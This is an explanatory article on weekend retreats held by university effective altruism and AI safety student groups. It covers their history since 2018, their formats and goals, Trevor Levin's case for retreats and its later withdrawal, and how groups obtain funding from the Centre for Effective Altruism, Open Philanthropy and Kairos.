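# Weekend retreats run by university AI safety and effective altruism groups

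## What student group retreats are and where they came from

A student effective altruism or AI safety retreat is a residential event of two or more days, usually away from campus, where members of one or several groups talk, plan careers and get to know each other and people already working in the field. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The organizers, who are the students or staff who run a group or plan its retreat, often invite experienced people as guests to talk with the attendees.

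In late March 2026, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT took students and professionals out of Boston for a weekend retreat. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon University student's day-by-day account of it. On Friday, Ross Nordby of the AI company Anthropic gave an interactive talk in which the audience estimated the probability of AI killing a billion people or more under various scenarios. Saturday's speakers came from AI companies and research nonprofits, except for one university researcher, David Bau, who advised starting a PhD only once you have something you need to teach other people. Small-group discussions and one-on-ones (conversations between two people about ideas, careers or plans) filled much of the remaining time. The student talked and thought from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and had a cold by Sunday. On the bus back, passengers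 were still arguing about whether to go into academia and how soon AI might take over research. The student still planned to go to graduate school but was less sure why, and felt oddly alone for a few days after getting home. Others who go to these weekends reported the same feeling.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports the two groups, holds these weekends in Essex, Massachusetts. According to its spring 2026 job advertisement for a Workshops and Events Lead, about 40 participants and 10 guests usually attend.

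### The term around the retreat

Student groups hold most of their activities on campus in the evenings. The Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism* page lists talks by experts, an eight-week introduction, a technical reading group on AI safety, hackathons and socials. Groups elsewhere offer a broadly similar mix.

The groups' main activity is an introductory reading and discussion course, usually called an intro fellowship, which typically has about eight weekly meetings. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) explains that the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that advises and funds EA groups, dropped the word "fellowship" from its online version because "program" described the activity better. The Oxford version, described in EA Oxford's *Effective Altruism Oxford's Arete Fellowship*, runs for six weeks. Fellows do one and a half to two hours of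 reading and exercises before each 90-minute discussion, and the topics include effective charities, the moral status of animals, future generations and AI safety.

AI safety groups copied the format and narrowed the subject to AI. At MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, about ten fellows meet each week with two facilitators, eat dinner, and do no work between meetings, according to the group's *Get Involved* page. They discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend, technical and policy responses, and careers.

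A retreat tends to come near the end of this course or soon after it. According to CAIAC's *News* (2025), members of Columbia's AI safety group went to the Harvard and MIT weekend retreat in Essex in mid-April 2025, where they also met students from Boston University and Georgia Tech. A week later, the group's facilitators had dinner together to mark the end of their eight-week courses.

Groups differ in how much a student must have done before attending a retreat. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST), which has about 95 members, generally expects people to finish an intro fellowship before applying for membership, and invites members each semester to a weekend of AI safety discussion "in the woods". But current intro fellows can also attend its joint weekends with MIT, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* page. Yale's EA group was stricter. In its *Yale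 '18-'19 Retreat Handover Doc* (2019), the organizers advised limiting the number of people they did not already know well, because newcomers lowered the level of discussion and some never came to another event.

Groups at four universities in the American Midwest held a retreat because some of their members had finished the fellowship and seen no obvious next step, so the organizers built the weekend around career planning, according to *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* (2022). Other groups use the retreat to close the year. In June 2026, nine members of the EA group at the University of Bath spent three nights in a house in the countryside after their exams. In *Reflections on the EA Bath Retreat 2026*, kashedtakes (2026) rated the handover from the old committee to the new one as the most useful session.

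### Kinds of retreat

In its guide for organizers, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) divides retreats into three formats. At an unconference, attendees propose and lead the sessions, which takes less of the organizers' time and gives students practice at speaking. At an objective-focused retreat, the sessions work towards one goal. The guide's example is a weekend for recent intro fellowship graduates to make progress on their career plans, which is almost exactly what the Midwestern groups ran. A casual retreat is for having fun and getting to know fellow members better. Most real weekends mix these formats. The Bath students spent their first two days on career planning, criticism of EA and plans for the next semester, then paid for a last day of leisure themselves.

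The same guide also divides retreats by who attends. A single university group usually brings 15 to 25 people and opens the retreat to everyone in the group, though some groups select attendees. City and national groups bring 25 to 50 or more, take formal applications, and attract more experienced people. Farestvedt (2024) found broadly similar sizes in *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, which covers 15 retreats paid for by Group Support Funding, the Centre's fund for groups' running costs. The median was 15 attendees for university groups and 29 for city and national ones. University retreats ranged from 7 to 45 people, however, so size alone doesn't reliably show which type a retreat is.

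Regional retreats, where several universities pool their members, have no category in the guide and can be larger than either type it lists. The Midwestern weekend had about 40 people, half of them applicants from the four groups and half invited organizers and professionals. At Bass Lake in California, Aiden and fellow organizers expected around 30 people and got 63, of whom 50 were university students. Canopy Retreats (2022), an organization set up to run such events for others, thought 15 to 30 was the best size and said that anything above 30 starts to feel like a party. It suggested that organizers with more than 50 people split the event or call it a small conference.

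The word "retreat" is disputed. *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, 2022) makes a widely linked case for the events, written by Trevor Levin, who organized retreats at Harvard. In August 2023 Levin added a note withdrawing much of the argument and saying that "retreat" had been the wrong term all along, because the events had enough subject matter to be called "workshops". A workshop is a retreat built more around teaching or discussing a subject, such as AI safety, than around the group itself. Groups at Harvard and MIT use both words for the same weekends.

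Outside organizations also use the word "workshop" for events they run for students, which are easy to confuse with a student group's own retreat. The best known are the Global Challenges Project's three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. Students apply as individuals. In 2025 they paid $35 for food and lodging and joined 20 to 35 others, according to the listing for the project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. The Global Challenges Project (2024) planned six of these for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Professional staff choose the participants and write the programme, and the participants return to different campuses afterwards. The organizers of a student group's retreat see the same people at the next week's meeting, which is a large part of why they hold retreats.

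The weekends in Essex do not fit neatly into either category. The Harvard and MIT groups help choose who comes and shape the sessions, but the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative wanted its new employee to spend half of a full-time job on booking, guests and programming. Student volunteers with exams cannot put in that much time, so evidence from Essex may not apply to a group of nine in a rented house.

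### Who pays for and supports them

A few organizations appear in nearly every account of these retreats. One is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which gives EA groups advice, templates, training and money. In 2024 its organizer support programme worked with 189 organizers in 34 countries, according to its *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder, provides much of the rest. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started it as a project with the charity evaluator GiveWell to decide where their own money should go, according to a conversation with Tuna published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Between 2022 and 2024, it recommended about $5.9 million for individual organizers of student groups on EA and related subjects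 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It has also paid operating costs for the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, according to its page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*.

Kairos, a nonprofit that started in mid-2024, trains people for AI safety work and supports the student groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it responsibility for funding AI safety group organizers (Kairos, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). According to Topaz of Kairos, it also took over the Global Challenges Project around the start of 2026 because the project's leaders had moved to other jobs. Since then Kairos (2026) has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and it expected to run six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. So if a student goes to a campus AI safety retreat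 one term and a Global Challenges Project workshop the next, the same foundation has quite possibly paid for both indirectly.

### Early models, 2018 to 2022

The Centre for Effective Altruism was already covering most of the cost of Yale's retreats in 2018 and 2019, about $1,400 each time, according to Yale EA. Kairos and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative did not exist yet, and organizers relied heavily on each other's write-ups. An early and widely used one came from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), which was not a university group. In March 2018 it held what it called an intense EA weekend for 25 people, from Friday evening to Sunday, at about €75 per person. About half were already active in the association. The organizers borrowed heavily from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organization that teaches reasoning techniques. One exercise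 they used was double crux, in which two people who disagree look for the underlying point that would change both their minds. The organizers spent around 200 hours on planning, activities and analysis, then published the whole programme hour by hour. They gave their reason for including each activity and, for many of them, the participants' scores for usefulness, fun, learning and networking.

Yale's group ran retreats in the fall of 2018, the spring of 2019 and the fall of 2019, each for about 18 core members, in Airbnb houses less than 60 miles from campus. They lasted one night in the fall and two in the spring, with structured activities during the day and a party afterwards. The group adapted its handover document, which it published in November 2019, from one by the EA group at Cambridge, so the practice was older than either of the well-known write-ups.

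The influence of the earlier retreats is unusually easy to trace. Organizers from Wisconsin–Madison, Chicago, Northwestern and Michigan commented under the Czech post that they were using it to plan a career retreat. The same four universities held the Midwestern weekend of 8–10 April 2022, on a timeline they had modelled on Yale's. Jessica McCurdy, who had written Yale's document and had by then joined the Centre for Effective Altruism to support university groups, was one of the Midwestern team's advisers. All three write-ups advise building the weekend towards a high point and recommend the "Pac-Man rule", under which people standing in a circle leave a gap for someone else to join. Other kinds of conferences use the rule too, so its appearance in all three is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem.

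McCurdy's new job was part of a rapid expansion. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (2021) estimated that 970 people had started an eight-week fellowship in one quarter, against 184 in the same quarter of 2020. The real growth was probably less than fivefold. The Centre was counting more of the fellowships than before, and it used the median for the half of in-person fellowships that had not reported numbers. Other figures also rose. Of the 17 universities the Centre cared most about, 13 now had a paid organizer, up from 6 the year before. Rothman and Gledhill reported that its programme for new groups grew from 7 groups in the fall of 2021 to 30 in the spring.

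As the number of groups and paid organizers grew, more people were able to put on retreats. The Centre had also begun taking organizers on retreats in the summer of 2021, one in the United States and one in Britain. Its staff tentatively concluded that these seemed important for motivation, but that the effect varied a lot depending on who was invited.

Enthusiasm for retreats peaked in April 2022. Within about three weeks, Levin argued that retreats might deserve to be a group's top priority because they affect what people decide to work on, the Global Challenges Project released a guide to running them, the Midwestern groups held theirs, and Canopy Retreats launched. Canopy hoped to support at least two retreats a month from September.

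### Separate AI safety groups

That same spring, Harvard students founded an AI safety group separate from the EA group, and by the fall it had a sister group at MIT. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), written by the organizers, describes how the groups went within three months from about 15 students reading papers together once a week to an intro fellowship with over 230 applicants and about 130 places. Around 60 of those fellows were still attending at the end. In March 2023, Nyandoro's *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team Amid Concerns*, in the student newspaper, reported that the Harvard team had 35 students from the two universities, so most people who took the course did not become regulars.

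The new groups recruited differently, advertising in advanced computer science and mathematics classes and presenting AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a way to do good. They still held retreats. Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had worked on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, organized two that term for a total of 85 people, with guests from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety research group Redwood Research.

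In November 2022, during that term, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and EA lost one of its largest sources of money. The Harvard and MIT weekend retreats continued. By spring 2026 there were five each academic year, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was hiring someone to increase the number to eight.

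## Deciding what the retreat should achieve

Students give up a weekend of coursework or rest for a retreat, and organizers give up a good deal more, so it needs to do something that an evening on campus can't. In April 2022, Trevor Levin argued that retreats do this because people come home having decided to do something different with their lives. Sixteen months later, Levin withdrew the argument, mostly because of second thoughts about what student groups are for.

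### Levin's argument

In one-on-ones at EA conferences, Levin repeatedly heard from people who had thought EA's reasoning about which problems matter most was basically right, but had carried on with other work until they went on a retreat and realized they ought to change course. If these accounts are typical, many students who don't act on EA ideas already more or less agree with them.

Levin partly blamed the setting. Intro fellowships and talks feel like classes, and students are used to discussing ideas in class without letting them affect what they do next. A student can argue well about whether AI might kill everyone and then apply for consulting internships the next day.

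The rest of the explanation is identity. Levin thought high-achieving students choose careers largely according to who they think they are, so changing plans can feel like losing part of themselves. Levin, a self-described public policy generalist, had also been choosing each next step to fit that description, and had to feel safe letting go of it before asking which path would do the most good.

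Levin thought a weekend away helped with both problems. Students can think about their plans for longer than an evening, and they do so among people who have already changed theirs, so a student who gives up one identity has company in trying another. Levin concluded that retreats were "massively more effective" than fellowships and talks, and could fit months or years of someone's thinking into a day or two.

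This only works if the committed people are there and have time to talk, and Levin's conditions mostly follow from that. Fewer than half the attendees should be newcomers, meaning people who have neither finished an introductory course nor read deeply on their own. Everyone should stay at least one night, preferably two. The schedule should leave plenty of time for one-on-ones, including walks, and the venue should have one obvious room where people gather when nothing is scheduled. Levin also wanted retreats to take place early in the semester, before students' schedules fill up, and attendees to hear throughout that they could make a difference to global problems. Levin was less sure about inviting professionals, but suggested at least one for every ten attendees unless the organizers were very short of time.

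The evidence for all this was thin. People at EA conferences have stayed involved, so Levin was unlikely to meet students who went on a retreat and later stopped participating. One reader, michaelchen, replied that retreats had mainly provided connections, without much extra motivation or ambition. Levin agreed that only a small minority of attendees would make big changes to their priorities, but thought this was still much more likely to happen at a retreat than at anything else a group runs.

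Some event organizers would be uneasy if Levin is right about the size of the effect. In *Improving EA events* (2022), Vaidehi and ES were slightly worried about someone completely reversing their plans at an event, though they were happy for an event to tip someone who had already been considering the change. By that standard, a lot depends on the first step of Levin's argument, that students already half agree before they arrive. If they do, a retreat completes a change they had begun on their own.

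### The withdrawal

The first reason Levin gave in August 2023 was that university groups should mainly help students learn a lot and get very good at things the world needs, which in practice means making the campus a good place to work and talk together. This view came partly from a former Columbia organizer's charge that retreats can manipulate students, and partly from experience with Harvard's AI safety team, which had opened an office in the fall of 2022 where members worked side by side. The organizers there believed the office had led to many more conversations than members would otherwise have had.

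The second reason was that retreats took more work than Levin had realized. Levin gave no new figures, but the earlier ones look low. In 2022 Levin estimated that a Harvard EA retreat for about 32 people took 10 to 12 hours to organize, but the venue provided the meals, the sessions were mostly ready, and Levin had run another retreat the month before. That earlier retreat, on policy in Washington, took about 35 hours, though Levin guessed at the time that it was the better value.

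The third reason, which follows from that guess, is that organizers should give an event a theory of change, the stated steps by which they expect it to produce its result, and build it around the interests and background of a particular audience. Levin's example was introducing early-career people who are interested in AI policy, but have never spent time in Washington, to people who work on it there. General bonding for a university group didn't meet this standard.

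Levin's preference for the word "workshop" is related to this reason. In May 2022, Rockwell had complained in *Should we call them something other than retreats?* that friends who heard "retreat" assumed a vacation, and that the word also suggested luxury and religion. A commenter, jwpieters, suggested choosing the name case by case, since some of these weekends really are a few days in the countryside to get to know people. That seems sensible, but an organizer has to know what the event is for before naming it.

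Levin still thought that groups should consider running retreats if they had the capacity and a need that a retreat would meet, and never said that retreats fail to change people's plans. So the psychological part of the argument remains plausible and poorly tested, but the withdrawal does undercut the idea that every group should run a retreat by default.

By then, the Harvard and MIT groups had run an event much like the one in Levin's example. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)* announces a long weekend in February 2023, just outside Washington, for people exploring or speeding up a career in AI policy or strategy. Students and early-career professionals from anywhere could apply if they already knew something about the risks of advanced AI. Harvard and MIT students who didn't could also come if they first completed three two-hour reading and discussion sessions.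 The programme included time with professionals and a role-played AI crisis.

More recently, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) followed a similar design. Over three days in Washington in August 2026, the institute planned to introduce people considering AI policy careers to officials, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. It reports that people who attended the year before now work at or have ties to places such as the White House science office and the Heritage Foundation. Some of them would surely have got there anyway, but because the institute knew what kind of job it hoped people would take, it could at least check whether they took one.

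### Five things a retreat can be for

Vaidehi and ES advise organizers not to start by wanting to run a particular kind of event. If the goal is for members of a university group to get to know each other, a dinner, a day hike or a group project might also work, and all are cheaper than a weekend away. This advice is common outside EA too. The UNC School of Government's *Designing Your Event* pairs each possible purpose of a one- or two-day retreat with the result it should produce, and tells organizers to choose activities that lead to that result.

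Most student retreats are best at building **friendships**. Farestvedt found that attendees mentioned deeper connections more often than any other benefit, and suggested that these might eventually matter to the world because acquaintances who become friends feel at home in the group, so they stay for years or become organizers, and people who stay do more good. The first part of this is close to what attendees reported, but Farestvedt inferred the later steps from feedback forms and interviews with 11 organizers and 4 attendees.

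An organizer who wants attendees to become friends should invite people who have met but don't know each other well. First-timers and fairly new members gain the most. The schedule needs shared meals, games and long stretches of free time. Funders may be harder to convince that friendship is worth paying for. Tristan's recommendations for EA's large conferences include both the argument that a community without friendships won't last and the objection that donors gave the money to improve the world, not to make EA members happier.

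**Career planning** suits people with a decision coming up. They need quiet hours to write and someone who knows the field to read what they write. The Centre for Effective Altruism recommends workshops that end in something tangible, such as a list of next steps to follow up on. According to Farestvedt, people who would get less out of a second casual retreat can still gain a lot from a career-planning one.

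Guests matter more here, and so does matching them with the right students. Tristan points out that "connection" can mean several things, and that each calls for different pairs. An organizer can pair strangers to widen their networks, or people working on similar problems to improve their research. For mentoring, one person should be well ahead of the other.

A retreat meant to build **subject knowledge** needs participants who start from a similar level. McCurdy's *Yale Retreat Handover Doc* (2019) describes seeking the 20 people at Yale who best understood EA and were most motivated to take part, and suggests that new members attend a concepts workshop first. The Washington workshop used three preparatory sessions to bring participants to a similar level without turning newcomers away. Leilani Bellamy, who ran Canopy Retreats, liked the idea of a week in which people read a whole textbook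 together. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* is a less extreme example. Over four days in late summer 2026, 24 people in Berkeley read primary sources on AI and defended assigned positions in debates. They also drafted memos about their careers, so the event had a second aim.

Whether a retreat succeeded can depend on what the organizers wanted it to achieve. edwardf8, a Carnegie Mellon student, arrived at the Harvard and MIT weekend in March 2026 suspicious of AI companies and keen on regulation. The student left with a better understanding of why people worried about AI go to work at those companies, but still wanted regulation and still wanted to go to graduate school. That is a good result if the aim was to help students understand AI safety, but it might disappoint an organizer who hoped to steer them straight into safety jobs.

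**Spotting promising members** is an aim that organizers mention less often, perhaps because it's awkward to announce. Organizers would invite people they don't yet know well and give them hard problems to work on in small groups. They would also need time to watch and listen, which is hard to find while handling meals. The Centre for Effective Altruism advises telling attendees what a retreat is for, but students who learn that the organizers are assessing them may stop admitting what they don't understand. Most AI safety groups seem to select people before the retreat. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of organizers' opinions from 13 groups in 2024, lists retreats among the events that groups reserve for members, who have usually at least finished an introductory course.

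**Training organizers** matters because a group may not survive if all its leaders graduate at once. The organizers in that summary called succession a significant challenge. This kind of retreat brings the incoming committee together with the outgoing one, or with organizers from other universities, and sets aside time for handover and for planning the next semester. Meeting organizers can also lead students to become organizers themselves. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons Learned from Starting an AI Safety University Group* that they met some at a Global Challenges Project workshop in May 2024, came away thinking that starting a group was achievable, and founded one at the University of British Columbia.

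AI safety groups also have to decide how soon they need results. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, argues that if AI will soon do most remote work, groups should favor small gatherings of knowledgeable people and prioritize graduate students, who could contribute within two or three years. A commenter disagreed with prioritizing graduate students, saying that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety. The piece also suggests that emotional support could become a group's most important function as students grow more distressed about AI. A retreat meant to provide that support might have no sessions on AI.

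Vaidehi and ES doubted that an event could do more than a couple of things really well. Yale's group had more or less all of the goals above. McCurdy lists a sense of community, dedication, retention, learning and careers. After the spring 2019 retreat, members' feelings about the community and their careers had barely changed, but how likely they were to read more on their own had changed more. The group could see this because it had asked about several outcomes.

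### How the Midwest retreat lost track of its aims

The organizers of the four-university Midwestern retreat in April 2022 thought about their goals more carefully than most, but the retreat still went wrong. They wrote that they had four goals but listed only three. In order of priority, they wanted to increase the number of highly engaged EAs, identify the most promising ones, and give students something practical to do after an intro fellowship.

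The organizers had sensible theories of change for the first and last goals, and survey questions to test them. Most of the students had little contact with EA beyond their own university group, so the organizers expected that meeting people from elsewhere would make EA seem a wider community and a more serious commitment. Before and after the retreat, they asked students how connected they felt and how many people in EA they would be comfortable asking for a favor. For the practical goal, they planned career workshops and asked students how likely they were to pursue a high-impact career.

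The organizers had only their own impressions to measure how well they identified promising people. They first planned to invite only promising newer members. About halfway through four months of planning, after talking to McCurdy and another adviser, Olivia Jimenez, they decided that half the attendees should be people already deeply involved. Around the same time, their priorities were shifting toward identifying the most promising people. By their own account, they noticed this shift too late and never rewrote the goals.

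So the team didn't change the programme. They had adapted it from an earlier retreat, with a day for getting to know each other, a day for careers and a day for habits that would keep people going. They had checked each session against their list of goals, but the list was out of date. Afterwards they admitted that they hadn't really designed the weekend for spotting people, mostly because they had relied on other organizers' material. They also said it had worked no better for this than ordinary one-on-ones would have, and one-on-ones cost less.

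The organizers concluded that they should have written down at the start what success would look like, and revisited it when they changed the guest list. The second step is easier to forget. They took some good advice about whom to invite, and this changed the retreat's purpose without anyone deciding to change it.

### A worked example

Imagine an AI safety group at a university with no AI safety researchers on its faculty. Twenty-five students finished its intro fellowship in the fall, but by February only six still attend its events. When the organizers ask some of the others why they stopped coming, most say they think the problem is real but have no idea what they could do about it.

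That suggests aiming for several of these students to have tried some actual AI safety work by the end of the semester. The organizers plan a two-night retreat for 14 fellowship graduates who have no project or summer plan yet, with four guests who entered the field recently enough to remember how they did it. Their theory of change might look like this, with made-up numbers that a real group would argue about.

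| Step | Why it should lead to the next one | Result to check |
|---|---|---|
| The right students come | They accept that the problem is real but have no next step | At least 12 of the 14 turn up, and 10 or more wrote on the sign-up form that they had no plan |
| Each student talks to two guests about their work | It's hard to plan for a job you can't picture | By Saturday night, each student can describe one project and what the first week of it would involve |
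| Each student writes a one-page plan, and a guest or another student comments on it | A written plan is easier to criticize and harder to forget | At least 10 leave with a page that has a first task, a date and someone else's comments |
| Students do the first task | A small start shows them whether they like the work | Two weeks later, 8 have sent an application, reproduced a published result or written something |
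| Some of them continue | Longer projects build skill and lead to further offers | Three months later, 5 are still working on a project or have joined a training program |

This shortens the agenda. The retreat doesn't need a committee handover, or an introductory talk on AI risk, since everyone has taken the course. The evenings can stay free because students are more likely to show a weak draft to someone they have relaxed with. Yale's group made a point of holding at least one event in the week after a retreat, and here that could be a dinner where people say whether they have begun.

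The table also helps the organizers work out what went wrong. If ten students write plans but only two start on them, a reminder or a partner to work with might fix that, but better guests won't. If hardly anyone can describe a project by Saturday night, the organizers probably chose the wrong guests or gave them too little time.

Five students out of 14 would be a very good result. Magdalena Wache surveyed the participants of an AI safety retreat four months afterwards, and 36 of them, a little over half, replied. Seven said that the retreat had influenced which area they chose to work in, and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. The imagined group should also ask the fellowship graduates who didn't come what they are doing by then. They aren't a fair comparison, because the keener students probably signed up for the retreat, but if five of them have found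 projects too, the retreat may have added very little.

A student who looks closely at the work and decides, for reasons they can explain, that it isn't for them should also count as a success at the planning step. Writing this rule down before the weekend would make the organizers less tempted to judge the retreat by how many people agree with them. They could also ask everyone to note their views on the way there, as edwardf8 did on the flight to Boston, so that each student can see afterwards which of their views changed and whether they still think the changes were justified.

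## Paying for a retreat, and what changed after 2022

The imagined AI safety group now needs beds and meals for 14 students and four guests. The Centre for Effective Altruism pays up to $150 per person for a two-night retreat, or up to $2,700 for a group this size, but the rules in its *Group Support Grants* exclude groups that focus on one cause. The AI safety group therefore has to ask Kairos. An EA group can use the Centre's money for an AI safety project of its own, so the university's EA group could probably rent the same house for the same weekend at the Centre's expense.

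### Applying for the money

The Centre's grants cover up to a year of running costs, such as books, snacks and room hire, and retreats are included in the same budget. By default, a smaller group can expect $400 to $1,500 a year, a medium one $1,500 to $4,500 and a larger one $4,500 to $9,000. Ten people at the full retreat rate of $150 each would use up a smaller group's money for the year. That rate is based on San Francisco prices, and the Centre expects groups in cheaper places to ask for less. The university retreats that Farestvedt studied received a median of $2,061 from the fund.

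The Centre is stricter about funding retreats than snacks, because retreats cost more and are often harder to organize. It pays for at most one retreat per semester and is less likely to approve one for a group that has never had a grant, so new organizers would do well to spend a semester on cheaper things first.

The Centre must approve one of the group's organizers before it processes the group's application. The organizer fills in a form and usually has a call of 20 to 25 minutes about EA and how to run a group. About three quarters of active lead organizers pass. Anyone who fails can try again after six months, and another main organizer can apply in the meantime. The group also fills in a budget template, where colored cells mark costs above the guidelines, and explains any of those costs it wants to keep. If the Centre agrees to the budget, it transfers the money after the organizer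 provides bank details and signs an agreement.

The Centre recommends applying two months ahead. For a retreat in early October, that means applying in early August, before some attendees have arrived at the university.

Most groups have the money sent to a personal bank account. The organizers keep receipts for anything over $500, ask the funder before using the money for another purpose, and report halfway through the grant and at the end. Missing reports have held up many groups' grants, so a new committee should check that the old one sent its reports.

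Retreats can easily end with money left over. If 18 people sign up and 14 come, as much as $600 may be unspent. Before spending it on something else, the group has to send the Centre for Effective Altruism a new application with a budget for the leftover money, asking for $0 if it needs no new funding. It has to return anything it can't use within six weeks. The rules were looser at the end of 2023. According to the Centre's *Group Support Funding*, groups then had to submit a new plan only if they had more than $200 left, and they had six months to use it.

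AI safety groups can apply for funding through Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which also provides mentoring. Kairos's *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* lists a July 28 deadline for the fall 2026 application, which took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions. Each organizer had to apply separately, and Kairos aimed to decide by August 3. When it launched the fellowship, Kairos offered each group an initial $500, which would cover three people at the Centre's retreat rate. Organizers therefore have to include a retreat in the longer-term budget they write with their mentor's help.

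Organizers who have already been through Pathfinder, or the program it replaced, can apply at any time of year for money without mentoring. Kairos aims to answer within a month, according to its *Pathfinder Support Grants*. The spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, has boxes for guest lectures, reading groups, pizza, conference trips and computing power, but none for retreats, so an organizer who wants money for one has to tick "other" and explain. Kairos may still be willing to fund retreats, since it wants to support more student-run events. Applicants can also agree on the form to have their details shared with organizations that are recruiting, and refusing doesn't hurt their chances.

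A nonprofit called BERI holds the money for most AI safety groups. It acts as their legal sponsor and gives them a payment card with a spending limit, so any money a group doesn't spend should stay with BERI.

Farestvedt mentions two other funding sources, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which is a separate grantmaker, and the European Union's Erasmus+ program, which can pay for events that bring together groups from several European countries. A student whose group has no money for a retreat can also apply alone to a Global Challenges Project workshop. In 2025, students from the Americas could ask the project for help with travel to Boston, and students from Europe, Africa and Oceania could ask for help with travel to Oxford.

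### Early 2022

Money was much easier to get in early 2022, and groups were advised to err on the side of asking for more. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could barely keep up with demand from the top universities it focused on. *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* reports that demand there for basic support, including funding, calls and places on organizer retreats, had more than tripled in a year. Organizers at those universities had also rated CEA's help a bit below the help they got from others. So CEA stopped running its programs for those universities and sent organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, which had just launched a University Organizer Fellowship.

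The fellowship was open to organizers at any university, and it paid them for their time and covered their groups' expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism later explained that Open Philanthropy's funding for expenses had been flexible, while its own had set amounts for each kind of purchase.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team had separate money for retreats. One reader of the Centre's *Apply for CEA event support* wasn't sure whether a group planning a retreat should apply to the events team or to the Centre's fund for groups. Another wanted more examples of what the team might fund. A staff member gave some but worried that people would stick too closely to them, and added, "Please stay imaginative." The team ended up mostly supporting small retreats for EA groups, particularly ones far from the movement's main hubs. It helped pay for the Midwestern career retreat, a student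 retreat on AI governance and a summit for African organizers in Cape Town.

With money this easy to find, organizers were probably shorter of time than of funding. Canopy Retreats tried to save them time by offering to help plan and run events for 5 to 50 people. It also recruited interns for the summer of 2022, who would learn by running events. It hoped to make retreats happen that otherwise wouldn't.

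Some people in EA were already uneasy about the spending. George Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, wrote that first conversations about EA often turned into defenses of its spending, as Rose recalled in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024).

### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had given heavily to EA causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and over the next year the Centre became more selective about what it paid for.

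In 2023 the Centre's events team stopped funding small community events but kept supporting EAGx, the regional conferences that local organizers run. The collapse was one of several reasons. There was less money for building the EA community, so events had to meet a higher standard, and the team's own analysis had found EAGx more cost-effective than the retreats. The team was also becoming more interested in events about particular causes, especially those meant to reduce threats to humanity's survival. And it had found retreats awkward to judge one at a time, because it sometimes had to ask a group's main funder whether an event was the best use of more money. Groups could still apply to other funders, including the Centre's groups team.

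The difficulty of judging single retreats had nothing to do with FTX. The comparison with EAGx, however, may have mattered only because money was short, since a funder with plenty of money can also pay for its second choice. The team didn't think the retreats had been a waste, and said many had led to very good results for the people who went.

At least one retreat that this fund had supported continued after the fund closed. A Midwestern career retreat with the same name ran in 2024, and Farestvedt includes it among the retreats paid for by the Centre's fund for groups, which set aside a third of its 2023 budget for retreats.

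The fund for groups has since become less generous, at least in its stated amounts. At the end of 2023, smaller groups could expect $2,500 to $4,500 a year, several times what the Centre offers them now. Part of the drop may be a change of labels, since the Centre has added a medium category that covers the whole of the old range for small groups. The limit for retreats is still $150, as it was in 2023, so inflation has reduced its real value.

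The Centre for Effective Altruism also paused payments to groups in June and July 2025. When it resumed them on August 11, it thought too few groups had been applying, according to its *Apply now Group Support Grants are back*. It also closed its separate fund for urgent requests, which had saved applicants very little time. The website mistakenly offered $15 per person instead of $150 for a two-night retreat, until a commenter, Kestrel, pointed out that this was less than the Centre would pay for one meal.

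Someone who later visited Canopy Retreats' launch announcement found the organization's website down. They asked whether the organization had moved, joined a larger one or just stopped, and apparently nobody answered. The same person had come across Skylark, which plans and runs events and seemed to have people from EA behind it. Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained Canopy's disappearance, so blaming it on FTX would be speculation.

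### New funders for the same groups

Open Philanthropy took on much of the funding for student groups in 2022, then handed off that responsibility between late 2024 and the summer of 2025.

On December 10, 2024, Rose announced that EA groups should apply to the Centre for funding starting in the new year. Funding student groups well takes a lot of attention. Open Philanthropy had little other contact with organizers, while the Centre already advised them and ran retreats for them. AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for the time being.

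Rose also announced that Open Philanthropy would stop offering pay to undergraduate organizers, whatever their group's cause. Its surveys had found that pay made organizers more motivated and led them to work more hours, but that other students often thought badly of it. Habryka objected in a comment that groups promoting cost-effectiveness shouldn't have to accept a less cost-effective arrangement to look frugal. Paying for retreats is also unusual at some universities, but Rose was happy to keep funding them because the benefits looked better for the cost.

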